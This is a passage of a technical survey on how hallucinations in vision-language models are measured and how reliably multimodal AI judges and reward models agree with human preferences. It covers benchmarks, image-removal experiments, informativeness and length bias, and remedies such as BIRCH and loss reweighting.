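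The same approach works for video. HallusionBench has 170 questions about sequences of frames, 101 of them about edited sequences, including some in reverse order. VideoHallucer, a benchmark specifically for video, pairs questions instead of images. Each clip has a basic question and one designed to provoke a hallucination. The questions cover categories such as relations between objects, the timing of events and fine details. *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. If both are yes-or-no questions, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%.

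Pairing makes guessing less likely to succeed, but someone still has to write each question and its answer in advance. If the questions cover only the order of events and a model's output also mentions a blue car, the benchmark cannot check the colour.

### Grading free answers against a written reference

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench to grade the longer answers that people get from a chatbot. The benchmark has 96 open questions, one for each combination of eight question types and 12 object topics. The types include counting, spatial relations and descriptions of the whole image. Sun and colleagues chose questions that made one version of LLaVA hallucinate.

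The grader was again GPT-4. Its public version accepted only text at the time, so Sun and colleagues gave it the question, the model's response, an answer written by a person, and the names of the kinds of object in the image. GPT-4 then rated the response and judged whether it contained a hallucination. In a check on two models, its judgments matched those of people in 94% of cases.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, compared more models on the same benchmark and found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations. They attributed this to the benchmark's incomplete text annotations. They kept GPT-4's ratings of how informative the answers were but had people judge the hallucinations.

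In one example from Sun and colleagues' paper, a person asked where a photograph was taken wrote that the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas" suggests an airport in Houston. Their model placed the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and mentioned handbags and suitcases. The person's answer supports Houston but neither confirms nor contradicts the baggage claim area. A grader without the photograph has to accept that detail, reject it or guess.

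The two findings on GPT-4's reliability are compatible. The 94% figure covers only two models, one of them the LLaVA model that Sun and colleagues had used to select the questions. If other models wrote more detail, or different detail, the grader would more often have to judge claims that the reference text doesn't cover. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench because they make few claims that could be wrong.

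Some audio benchmarks use a similar arrangement with newer graders. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, questions that assumed a sound which was not in the recording. GPT-5.2 read each answer alongside the correct information and decided whether the answer had accepted the false assumption. It agreed with people 92.4% of the time on 200 examples. This task is narrower than MMHal-Bench's, because the grader needs only the information that one particular sound is absent. An answer that rejects that sound but invents another still passes.

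*HalluAudio* (2026) relies more on human preparation. It has over 5,000 questions about speech, environmental sounds and music, and people checked the questions and answers in several rounds.

### From benchmark scores to free-form answers

Yu and colleagues had people correct the hallucinations in about 1,400 responses from a VLM. Only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects. Another 20.3% concerned positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes such as colour, and the rest concerned actions and other errors. Neither CHAIR nor POPE tests for any of the errors that don't concern objects.

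They also compared automatic and human checks of several models. The automatic check searched detailed descriptions for objects absent from the image, using MSCOCO's labels, as CHAIR does. Human annotators marked every kind of hallucination in 146 responses per model. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination.

| Model | Objects, automatic check | Objects, human check | Any kind, human check |
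|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 63.0 | 46.6 | 80.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 25.9 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 21.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 22.6 | 45.9 |

Yu and colleagues' model, RLHF-V, did slightly better than GPT-4V on objects in both the automatic and human checks, but people found some kind of hallucination in more of its responses than in GPT-4V's. The two checks used different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between their results. However, the last two columns describe the same responses. More than half of RLHF-V's responses contained a hallucination, but only about a fifth contained one about an object.

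Newer models show a similar pattern. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 of 14.5% on whether objects exist, 23.3% on their attributes and 28.5% on the relations between them. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 22.0%, 26.0% and 37.0%. On yes-or-no questions the two models were almost equal, at 21.5% for GPT-5.2 and 21.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. On visual question answering, which allows fuller answers, their rates were 32.1% and 40.2%, a difference of about eight points that would not have shown up on yes-or-no questions alone.

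Some evidence suggests that a model's answers to short questions predict what it writes. Li and colleagues compared POPE answers with captions from the same models. Of the 1,445 objects for which MiniGPT-4 answered no, only five appeared in its captions. None of the objects for which InstructBLIP answered no appeared in its captions. But these comparisons covered only objects, and InstructBLIP's captions averaged fewer than nine words. Sun and colleagues found that yes-or-no results sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions.

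A good score on CHAIR or POPE is reasonable evidence that a model seldom names common objects that are absent, but poor evidence that a long answer gets the number, position or colour of objects right. A developer who used the score as a reward would not be training for those details. MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of claim, but a good score there may reflect cautious answers or a reference text that lacks the detail to expose errors.

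If the grader were given the image, it would no longer need annotations, but its verdicts would depend on its own perception. *HalluScope* (2026) tested how well models diagnose hallucinations. On a scale where 100 means finding every hallucination with no false alarms, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 58.6 and GPT-5 52.1.

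## How often model judges agree with people on images and video

Researchers test how reliable vision-language models are as judges by collecting pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and counting how often the model picks it.

### How a preference benchmark works

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) uses the standard format, in which each item has a prompt that includes an image, a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* answer. One item pairs an image of a traffic light with the question of how many directions a car stopped there could go when the light turns green. The chosen answer is three, based on a sign with three arrows, and the rejected answer is two. The judge receives the prompt and both answers, labelled A and B, and names the better one. Its accuracy is the share of items on which it names the chosen answer.

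The labels come from people or from an answer key. For captions and other long answers, three experts compared each pair, and Yasunaga and colleagues dropped the pair if all three disagreed or most saw no difference. Short questions had known answers, so the researchers paired the correct answer with a wrong one. On those items, a judge counted as agreeing with people has only picked the correct answer.

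A judge that tosses a coin will be right on about half the pairs, so 50% is the chance level. A judge that always picks A also gets 50% if the chosen answer is A as often as B. Many judges favour one position, so researchers shuffle the answers or show every pair in both orders.

### The first benchmarks for images

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tests judges on 1,250 pairs built from general requests, hallucinations and reasoning problems. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored only 62.5% and 62.4%. Many smaller models did worse than chance. Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 33.9% across the three categories and got 19.1% on hallucinations.

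A judge can score that far below 50% because of how the researchers picked the pairs. For general requests and hallucinations, they had four small models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, judge every candidate pair three times, and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong.

Li, Wei and colleagues concluded that judges struggle more with perception than with reasoning. The judges' error rate was above 67% on pairs that depended on recognising things or confirming that they were present, compared with 41.8% on reasoning pairs. But the reasoning pairs did not go through the filter, so at least part of this difference comes from how the pairs were selected.

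Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs, which were not selected for being ones that small models get wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first in early 2025 at 72%. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists higher scores for newer models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 78.2%. On VL-RewardBench, it lists the same two models at 70.5% and 68.6%.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

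In both of those benchmarks, the judge compares written answers. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, added generated images. Their benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

- generating an image from a text prompt
- editing one or more images as instructed
- producing a sequence of text and images, such as an illustrated story
- solving visual reasoning problems, sometimes with the help of sketches

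The judge saw each pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | Generation | Editing | Text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
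| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

GPT-4o was close to chance on reasoning. Many benchmarks have used it as their evaluator, but Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for judging leading systems. Some older specialised scorers did worse. ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences between generated images, got 54.0% on image generation. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models were trained on the output of earlier generators and judge newer ones less accurately.

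A more recent judge, from *MJ1* (2026), beat Gemini 3 Pro's average of 76.3% while using only 3 billion parameters at a time. Its training rewarded verdicts consistent with what the judge reported about the images.

Small differences between judges' scores mean little here. With 1,000 pairs, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are practically tied on editing. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found some margins in its own comparisons too small to confirm with the available pairs. One would require 3.5 times as many reasoning pairs as Multimodal RewardBench 2 has, and another would require 13 times as many pairs as the first Multimodal RewardBench has released.

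#### How the pairs were selected

Hu and colleagues compare these scores with a figure of over 90% for people. For the first three tasks, three professional annotators labelled each pair without knowing which system had produced which answer. The researchers then removed pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating near the middle of the scale or a tied vote. About half the pairs remained, and on these the annotators agreed with one another on 95.6% of the verdicts. This figure is high partly because the researchers removed the pairs that divided people. They did not measure it by giving a new group of people the judges' task.

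Hu and colleagues had earlier removed pairs that were too easy for models. Nine models judged each candidate pair from these three tasks in both orders, and the pair was dropped if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts favoured the same answer. This filter makes the benchmark harder, so a judge that scores 75% on it would probably agree with people more often on an unfiltered set.

The researchers discarded pairs as easy when nearly all nine models agreed on them. They did this before anyone had labelled the pairs, so they could not tell whether the models were right. They would have discarded a pair even if the models had preferred an image with a flaw that only people noticed. The benchmark may therefore contain few of the mistakes that current judges share, and adding a second judge would not catch those mistakes.

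GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in the filtering and Gemini 3 Pro did not, which might have affected their scores slightly. This cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's largest lead, 9.3 points over GPT-5 on reasoning, because the reasoning pairs were not filtered this way. In each of those pairs, the better answer had to reach the known solution, and all three annotators had to find no major error in its reasoning. The worse answer had either the wrong solution or reasoning that all three annotators considered seriously flawed.

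#### Where the judges went wrong

Agreement varied widely with the kind of edit. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 84.6% of pairs where the edit involved a lot of text, but only 68.5% where it combined several images. A policy trained on this judge would get more reliable feedback about text than about combining images, such as whether it had put the right jacket on the right person.

Judges were also worse at comparing two outputs from the same system. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% when the two images came from different systems and 70.4% when both came from the same one. Outputs from a single system tend to differ in smaller ways. The lower figure is more relevant to training, where a reward model usually compares or scores many attempts by the same policy.

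On the reasoning task, some answers included images, such as sketches made along the way, and others were plain text. GPT-5 picked the better answer 88.2% of the time when that answer was the one with images, but only 38.9% of the time when it was the plain-text one, which is worse than guessing. The gap was 49.3 points for GPT-5, 36.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 27.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro.

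The illustrated answer is the right choice in about half of these pairs, so a judge that always chose it would score close to 50%. In training with such a judge, however, a policy could earn more reward by adding sketches whether or not they helped, although Hu and colleagues did not test this.

Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts per pair from the same judge helped little. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini models improved by about one point, and Qwen3-VL models did not improve. The judges seem to make the same mistakes each time, like the people who watched the robot hand through one camera.

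#### Choosing the best of several outputs

Despite these weaknesses, judges that score higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2 also tend to pick better outputs in use. Hu and colleagues tested this with *best-of-N selection*, in which a system produces several outputs and a judge picks one. They generated eight candidates for each prompt, and each of seven judges chose a winner through a knockout tournament. They repeated this for two systems on each of four outside benchmarks. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of the outputs it picked was above 0.8 in every case.

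With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%. The image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on a test of how well images match their prompts.

This is good evidence that the accuracy figures are useful for ranking judges, although seven judges are few for estimating a correlation. It is weaker evidence about training, because choosing among eight ordinary outputs has little chance of exposing a judge's weak spots, while training can make a rare flaw common if the judge rewards it.

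### Judges of video

Judges have generally scored lower on video. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 judges on 1,563 pairs of answers about clips of up to ten minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 63.6%, and GPT-4o got 57.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.9% on pairs of short answers about what happens in a clip, where the judge just had to tell a correct option from a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, scored 67.5% on the whole benchmark in *You Only Judge Once*, which gave each category equal weight.

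Zhang and colleagues made these questions hard on purpose. For most categories, they removed questions that a strong model could answer without the video, and then those that a small model could answer with it. The first step makes it more likely that a judge has to watch the video to score well, and the second lowers every judge's score.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, Video Understanding Reward Bench, with 2,100 pairs of answers. The answers average more than 1,100 words because they include the model's full reasoning, and the videos last up to an hour. In each pair, only the chosen answer reaches the known solution. GPT-5.2 scored 62.9%. A much smaller reward model that the researchers trained on video comparisons scored 63.8%, while several judges trained only on text or still images scored below 50%.

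In the test that produced those low scores, each judge that compared two answers did so eight times per pair, in randomly swapped order. It got credit only if it picked the answer labeled as better more often than the other, so a four-to-four tie counted as wrong. Wei and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but a judge that tossed a coin each time would score only about 36%, so a judge at 48% is not worse than guessing. Flex-Judge, which learned from text alone, got 37.3%, about what coin tosses would give.

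In the repeated trials, judges also favoured one answer position over the other. GPT-5.2 picked one position about 20 percentage points more often, and for one open model the difference was 40 points. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot have this bias, and the one Wei and colleagues trained was their most accurate.

#### Weak judges and generous scores

A pairwise test cannot show whether a judge is too generous, because one answer has to win. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had judges rate single answers about short videos from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA, an early open model, gave all five systems it judged, weak and strong, average scores close to 4 on nearly every kind of question. LLaMA-VID, another early model, was almost as generous to both weak and strong systems.

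For comparison, Liu and Zhang had a group of text-only models read a reference answer, debate and agree on a score. This group gave LLaMA-VID's own answers averages below 2. They measured each judge's agreement with the group using weighted Cohen's kappa, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Video-LLaVA scored between about −2 and 3. GPT-4o exceeded 50 on several kinds of question and reached 60.4 on those about social situations.

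Adding more judges lowered agreement. Liu and Zhang gave GPT-4o the reviews written by four weaker judges and asked it for a final rating. Its agreement with the text-only group never rose above 42.5 on any kind of question. Selecting only the more reliable judges for each kind of question helped somewhat, but GPT-4o still did better alone, apparently because the mistaken reviews influenced its ratings. Training Video-LLaVA to understand videos better improved its agreement only slightly, and it still gave high ratings.

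Nobody checked the ratings against human ones, and GPT-4o, working from text alone, was in the group that set the standard. This probably makes it look like a better judge than it is. The models are also old. The finding that the weak judges rate generously is still convincing, because a judge that gives almost everything a 4 can't be distinguishing good answers from bad, whatever standard it is compared with.

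#### Collections of 100 hours

PlaylistEval, Islam and Song's benchmark in which judges receive 128 frames from about 100 hours of video, does not use human preferences as labels. For each question, a model wrote a correct answer and then four worse versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. Any two versions can form a pair, and the one with milder errors is labelled the better answer. People agreed with the label in 93.0% of the 152 pairs they checked.

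The best of 17 judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash, picked the better answer in 75.4% of the 630 pairs when a search tool chose the frames, and in 71.0% when the frames were evenly spaced. Qwen 3.8 Max followed with 73.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra with 72.5%. Three models specially trained as judges scored between 47.8% and 52.7%, so their training on short material did not help here. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed about half the verdicts of some weaker judges.

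The best score is higher here than on ten-minute clips, possibly because the judges are newer and the pairs are of a different kind. Islam and Song also removed sets of wrong answers that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, could not rank correctly when given the relevant video and notes on the planted errors. This ensured that the errors were visible, but it also excluded any that a capable model could not confirm even when told where to look. This filtering may be one reason so few of the mistakes they inspected came from misreading a frame.

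### How far the scores can be trusted

GPT-4o scored 71.5% on the first Multimodal RewardBench, 62.4% on VL-RewardBench, 59.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 57.0% on VideoRewardBench. These benchmarks differ in their tasks and in their rules for which pairs of responses to keep, so comparing judges on the same benchmark is safer than comparing one judge's scores across several. None of these percentages measures how often a judge errs in ordinary use.

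Human labels also limit what these benchmarks can measure. When three annotators prefer an image because none of them noticed a sixth finger, the benchmark penalizes a judge that does notice it. People miss many details in images and recordings, and benchmarks that keep only the pairs on which people agree leave out many of the cases where a person would have needed help. An accuracy of 76% is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do on material that people cannot check.

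A judge can also reach the correct verdict without using the image. In the first Multimodal RewardBench, 508 pairs test for social bias with questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor. The correct answer is always "unclear", so a judge could get every pair right by preferring that word. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) left the benchmark's safety questions out of its tests for this reason. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that some of its own reward models got their scores on these pairs because of the length of the answers.

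Other clues can be subtler, such as a confident tone or a detail that sounds implausible. If the wording reveals the better answer in half of a benchmark's pairs, a judge that ignored the images would get all of those right and could guess half of the rest correctly, for a score of 75%.

A judge comparing two generated images for the same prompt has no basis for choosing between them without seeing them. But it might still prefer the sharper or more colourful image without checking whether it shows, for example, the five people the prompt asked for.

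Changing how much of a video a judge receives gives some indication of whether the judge uses it. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of frames from one to 64, the accuracy of LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained as a judge, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, so it evidently used the extra frames. MM-RLHF-Reward hardly changed, but it was close to chance and had little accuracy to lose. Islam and Song tried to make the video indispensable by discarding sets of five answers that two text-only models both ranked entirely correctly. The remaining sets could still contain clues in the text that would decide a single pair. Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered their judges' accuracy by 2 to 7 points. A judge that starts at 75% would keep most of its advantage over guessing after a loss of that size.

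## Experiments that take the image away from the judge

A simple way to find out whether a judge needs an image is to withhold it and count how many verdicts are still right. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this on two benchmarks of paired answers: the pairwise part of MLLM-as-a-Judge, with 7,756 pairs, and VL-RewardBench, which contains many pairs that small models get wrong. Each judge compared the answers once with the image and once with only the text. The *image reliance score* is the difference between the two results:

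image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | Score | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
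| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

Two of the LLaVA models did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image. On VL-RewardBench, every judge did better with the image, but by less than 5 points.

Some of these differences look larger when measured from the chance level of 50%. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o was 11.1 points above chance with the image and 7.9 without it, so it lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, it lost only 6% of that advantage.

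The score also reflects only the net change. If removing the image corrects 100 verdicts and makes 110 others wrong, accuracy hardly changes, even though the image affected 210 verdicts.

### A preference for the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues then looked for what the judges relied on instead. They define *informativeness* as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They told GPT-4o to ignore correctness and pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People agreed with its choice in 91% of the pairs they checked from one benchmark and 94% from the other.

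People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. In the other 32%, the misleading pairs, they preferred the less informative answer, so a judge that favours detail chooses wrongly. *Informativeness bias* is a judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the misleading pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Informativeness bias |
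|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

GPT-4o's 26.3% on the misleading pairs is far worse than chance. Its two accuracies together imply that it chose the more informative answer about 82% of the time, while people did so 68% of the time. A program that always chose that answer would therefore score 68% on this benchmark without seeing the images, and no judge in the study scored higher under the standard procedure.

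GPT-4o's overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many misleading pairs a benchmark contains. If their share is m, its accuracy is

(1 − m) × 85.3 + m × 26.3.

This gives 66.4% when m is 0.32 and 55.8% when m is 0.5. Zou and colleagues found the same drop, to around 55%, when they discarded pairs until half of the remainder were misleading. They consider the lower figure closer to the judges' real performance. But the right share depends on the answers a judge will receive, and there is no more reason to expect an even split than the original one. If more than about 60% of pairs were misleading, GPT-4o would do worse than guessing. A policy trained on its verdicts might raise the share, since invented details make an answer both more informative and less accurate.

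The image did help on the misleading pairs. Every judge relied on it more there than on the other pairs, and removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. An overall score can hide this. With 32% misleading pairs, a hypothetical gain of 14.6 points in accuracy on those pairs and a hypothetical loss of 4 points on the rest would raise overall accuracy by only about 2 points, even though the two effects differ by 18.6 points, the largest gap in the study.

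Informative answers tend to be longer, so some of this bias could be the familiar preference for length. Zou and colleagues measured GPT-4o's length bias in the same way and found it was 32.9 points. To control for length, they had GPT-4o pad the shorter answers without adding information, then kept only pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. The bias that isn't due to length may be somewhat smaller than 44.6 points, because padding makes an answer repetitive and the judge could have marked it down for that.

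The instructions probably contribute too. Common judging prompts list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and only accuracy clearly requires seeing the image. A judge that gave all five equal weight would often choose a detailed answer with a mistake in it.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Zou and colleagues corrected what they considered human errors in both benchmarks before running their tests. For example, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a photograph that clearly shows many more. Such a correction is reasonable, but it can turn an ordinary pair into a misleading one. An independent group not looking for informativeness bias might have changed different labels.

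### The park bench

One of the study's examples pairs a photograph of a park bench with a question about the park's name. The name does not appear in the picture, and one of the two answers points this out. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred the answer without a name, but the judge chose the one with the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image contained no sign of the park's name.

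Phi-4-multimodal made a similar mistake with a photograph of a cat on a black laptop. It preferred a description that called the laptop silver, although it had written "black" in its own description.

These models could read the evidence but did not use it in their verdicts, much like the judges Khan and colleagues saw, which named an error and then ignored it in the score. The models may also never have checked the bench or the laptop while judging, since a judge can compare two answers by their wording without looking at the image, as it would have to do to answer a question about the bench.

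Zou and colleagues report that judges often answer correctly themselves and then choose the wrong candidate. Individual examples cannot show how often this happens, but their next experiment gives some indication, because it had the judge write its own answer first and then compare the candidates against it.

This worked for the park bench, but GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose by only 5.5 points, to 31.8%. If its own answers had usually been right and it had followed them, the rise should have been much larger. Either many of those answers were wrong or incomplete, or GPT-4o kept choosing the more informative candidate despite them.

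Accuracy on the other pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7% because the judge began to reject true details that its reference omitted. One candidate answer said that some red street signs meant "no entry" and stood at the start of the street. GPT-4o treated the location as unsupported because its own reference answer did not mention it.

### BIRCH: correcting the answers first

The remedy that Zou and colleagues propose builds the reference from the candidates themselves, so that it covers the details the judge has to check. They call it BIRCH, for Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor. It has three steps:

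1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects mistakes and removes unsupported claims, with a note explaining why.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, the *anchor*.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

If a candidate mentions a "Boeing 747" but the picture shows only a large passenger plane, the anchor reads "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model cannot be confirmed. A candidate that specifies the model then conflicts with the anchor, while one that correctly describes the plane's surroundings does not lose credit for the extra detail.

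All eight judges in this test improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained the most, rising from 65.3% to 75.1% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. GPT-4o rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. Its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on the misleading pairs and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the others, so reducing one kind of error no longer increased the other.

That 45.3% is still below chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on misleading pairs, at 52.0%, among the five judges whose results Zou and colleagues break down this way. The method also roughly doubled the time per pair for the one model they timed, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

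BIRCH can fail at either the correction or the comparison. In one case, a chart showed 5,200 million likes and a candidate answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor, which supported the wrong answer. In another case, the question was what filled a boy's balloon. The anchor was correct, but the judge still preferred a more informative answer that never addressed the question.

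The gains were smaller for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, and the researchers attribute this to those models' weaker vision. BIRCH makes a judge use what it can perceive, so it offers little help with a flaw that only the policy can perceive.

### Reward models that learn from the text alone

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, removed images during training as well as testing. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing the component that produces text with one that produces a score. The models learned from pairs of answers in three existing datasets:

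- VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V judged the answers
- POVID, in which the rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations added
- RLHF-V, in which people corrected the hallucinations in a model's answers

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each dataset. The table shows the percentage of new pairs from the same dataset in which each model scored the better answer higher.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
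|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Text only | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With images | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A reward model that never received an image picked out the hallucinated answer in POVID 99.5% of the time. This seems to be because POVID creates its rejected answers by adding hallucinations, which often introduce description that the question did not ask for. A model can therefore learn to mark down irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. Li and colleagues call such patterns *text-only shortcuts*.

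A shortcut learned from one dataset may not work on another. When Li and colleagues tested each image-trained reward model on the two datasets it had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID was perfect on that dataset but got 47.8% on RLHF-V. The amount of training data mattered little, since training on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions instead of 79,000 reduced accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

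The datasets also differ in how their creators chose the better answer, which could account for part of the loss. To link the loss to shortcuts, Li and colleagues divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether the text-only model judged them correctly. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some pairs are hard or mislabelled, and both models would tend to fail on those, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap.

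Their remedy gives more weight to training pairs that the text alone does not settle. A text-only copy of the reward model trains alongside the main one. Each model has a *loss* for every pair, which is high when it predicts the preferred answer badly. The main model's loss on a pair then counts in proportion to

text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

If the text-only copy has a loss of 0.9 and the main model has a loss of 0.3, the weight is 0.75. If the pair is easy to judge from the text alone and the copy's loss is only 0.1, the weight falls to 0.25. The developers can discard the copy after training, so the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

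Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This is better evidence that shortcuts caused much of the loss, because the data and the model stayed the same. But the reweighted models were still almost 12 points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets than on the original ones.

The difference also affected which answers the reward models selected. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, and a reward model picked one. Selection by the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. GPT-4o graded the selected answers, so its weaknesses as a judge may have affected these scores.

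### What a small drop can mean

If removing the image barely changes a judge's accuracy, the judge may be ignoring the image, or it may be examining the image carefully even though the text already gives the answer away. The judge's accuracy with the image helps distinguish these explanations.

On POVID, the reward models were almost perfect with or without images. Since the text was enough, we can't tell from the small drop how well a model could use an image if it had to. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a judge that always chooses the more informative answer is right only 68% of the time. A judge that also checked the facts in the image should do considerably better, and then lose accuracy when the image is removed. GPT-4o scored about 66% with and without the image. Its small drop therefore suggests that it got little from the image, whether because it ignored the image, misread it or gave it too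 little weight. Noisy human labels would limit even a perfect judge's score, but probably not to 66%.

Benchmarks that ask questions about images can give away even more. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six of them, and four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of that was luck, since one benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, and guessing gets half of those right. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than radiologists and every leading vision model they tested. The wording of the questions clearly revealed many of the answers.

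The way researchers remove the image also affects the score. GPT-5.1 usually did better when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without comment than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A researcher who used only the second version would underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

Models depend on images when the text is not enough. After *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) rewrote questions to remove clues from the wording, open models had negligible accuracy without images. Judges also show some of this dependence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges accepted or rejected single answers, and replacing the picture with a blank one made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

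Zou and colleagues' judges are also well behind the current best models. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, using questions that human reviewers had confirmed required the image. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again with the image replaced by a black one. The researchers divided the fall in the score by the largest fall possible. For a judge that went from 9 to 3, the largest possible fall is from 9 to 1, so the result would be 6/8, or 0.75.

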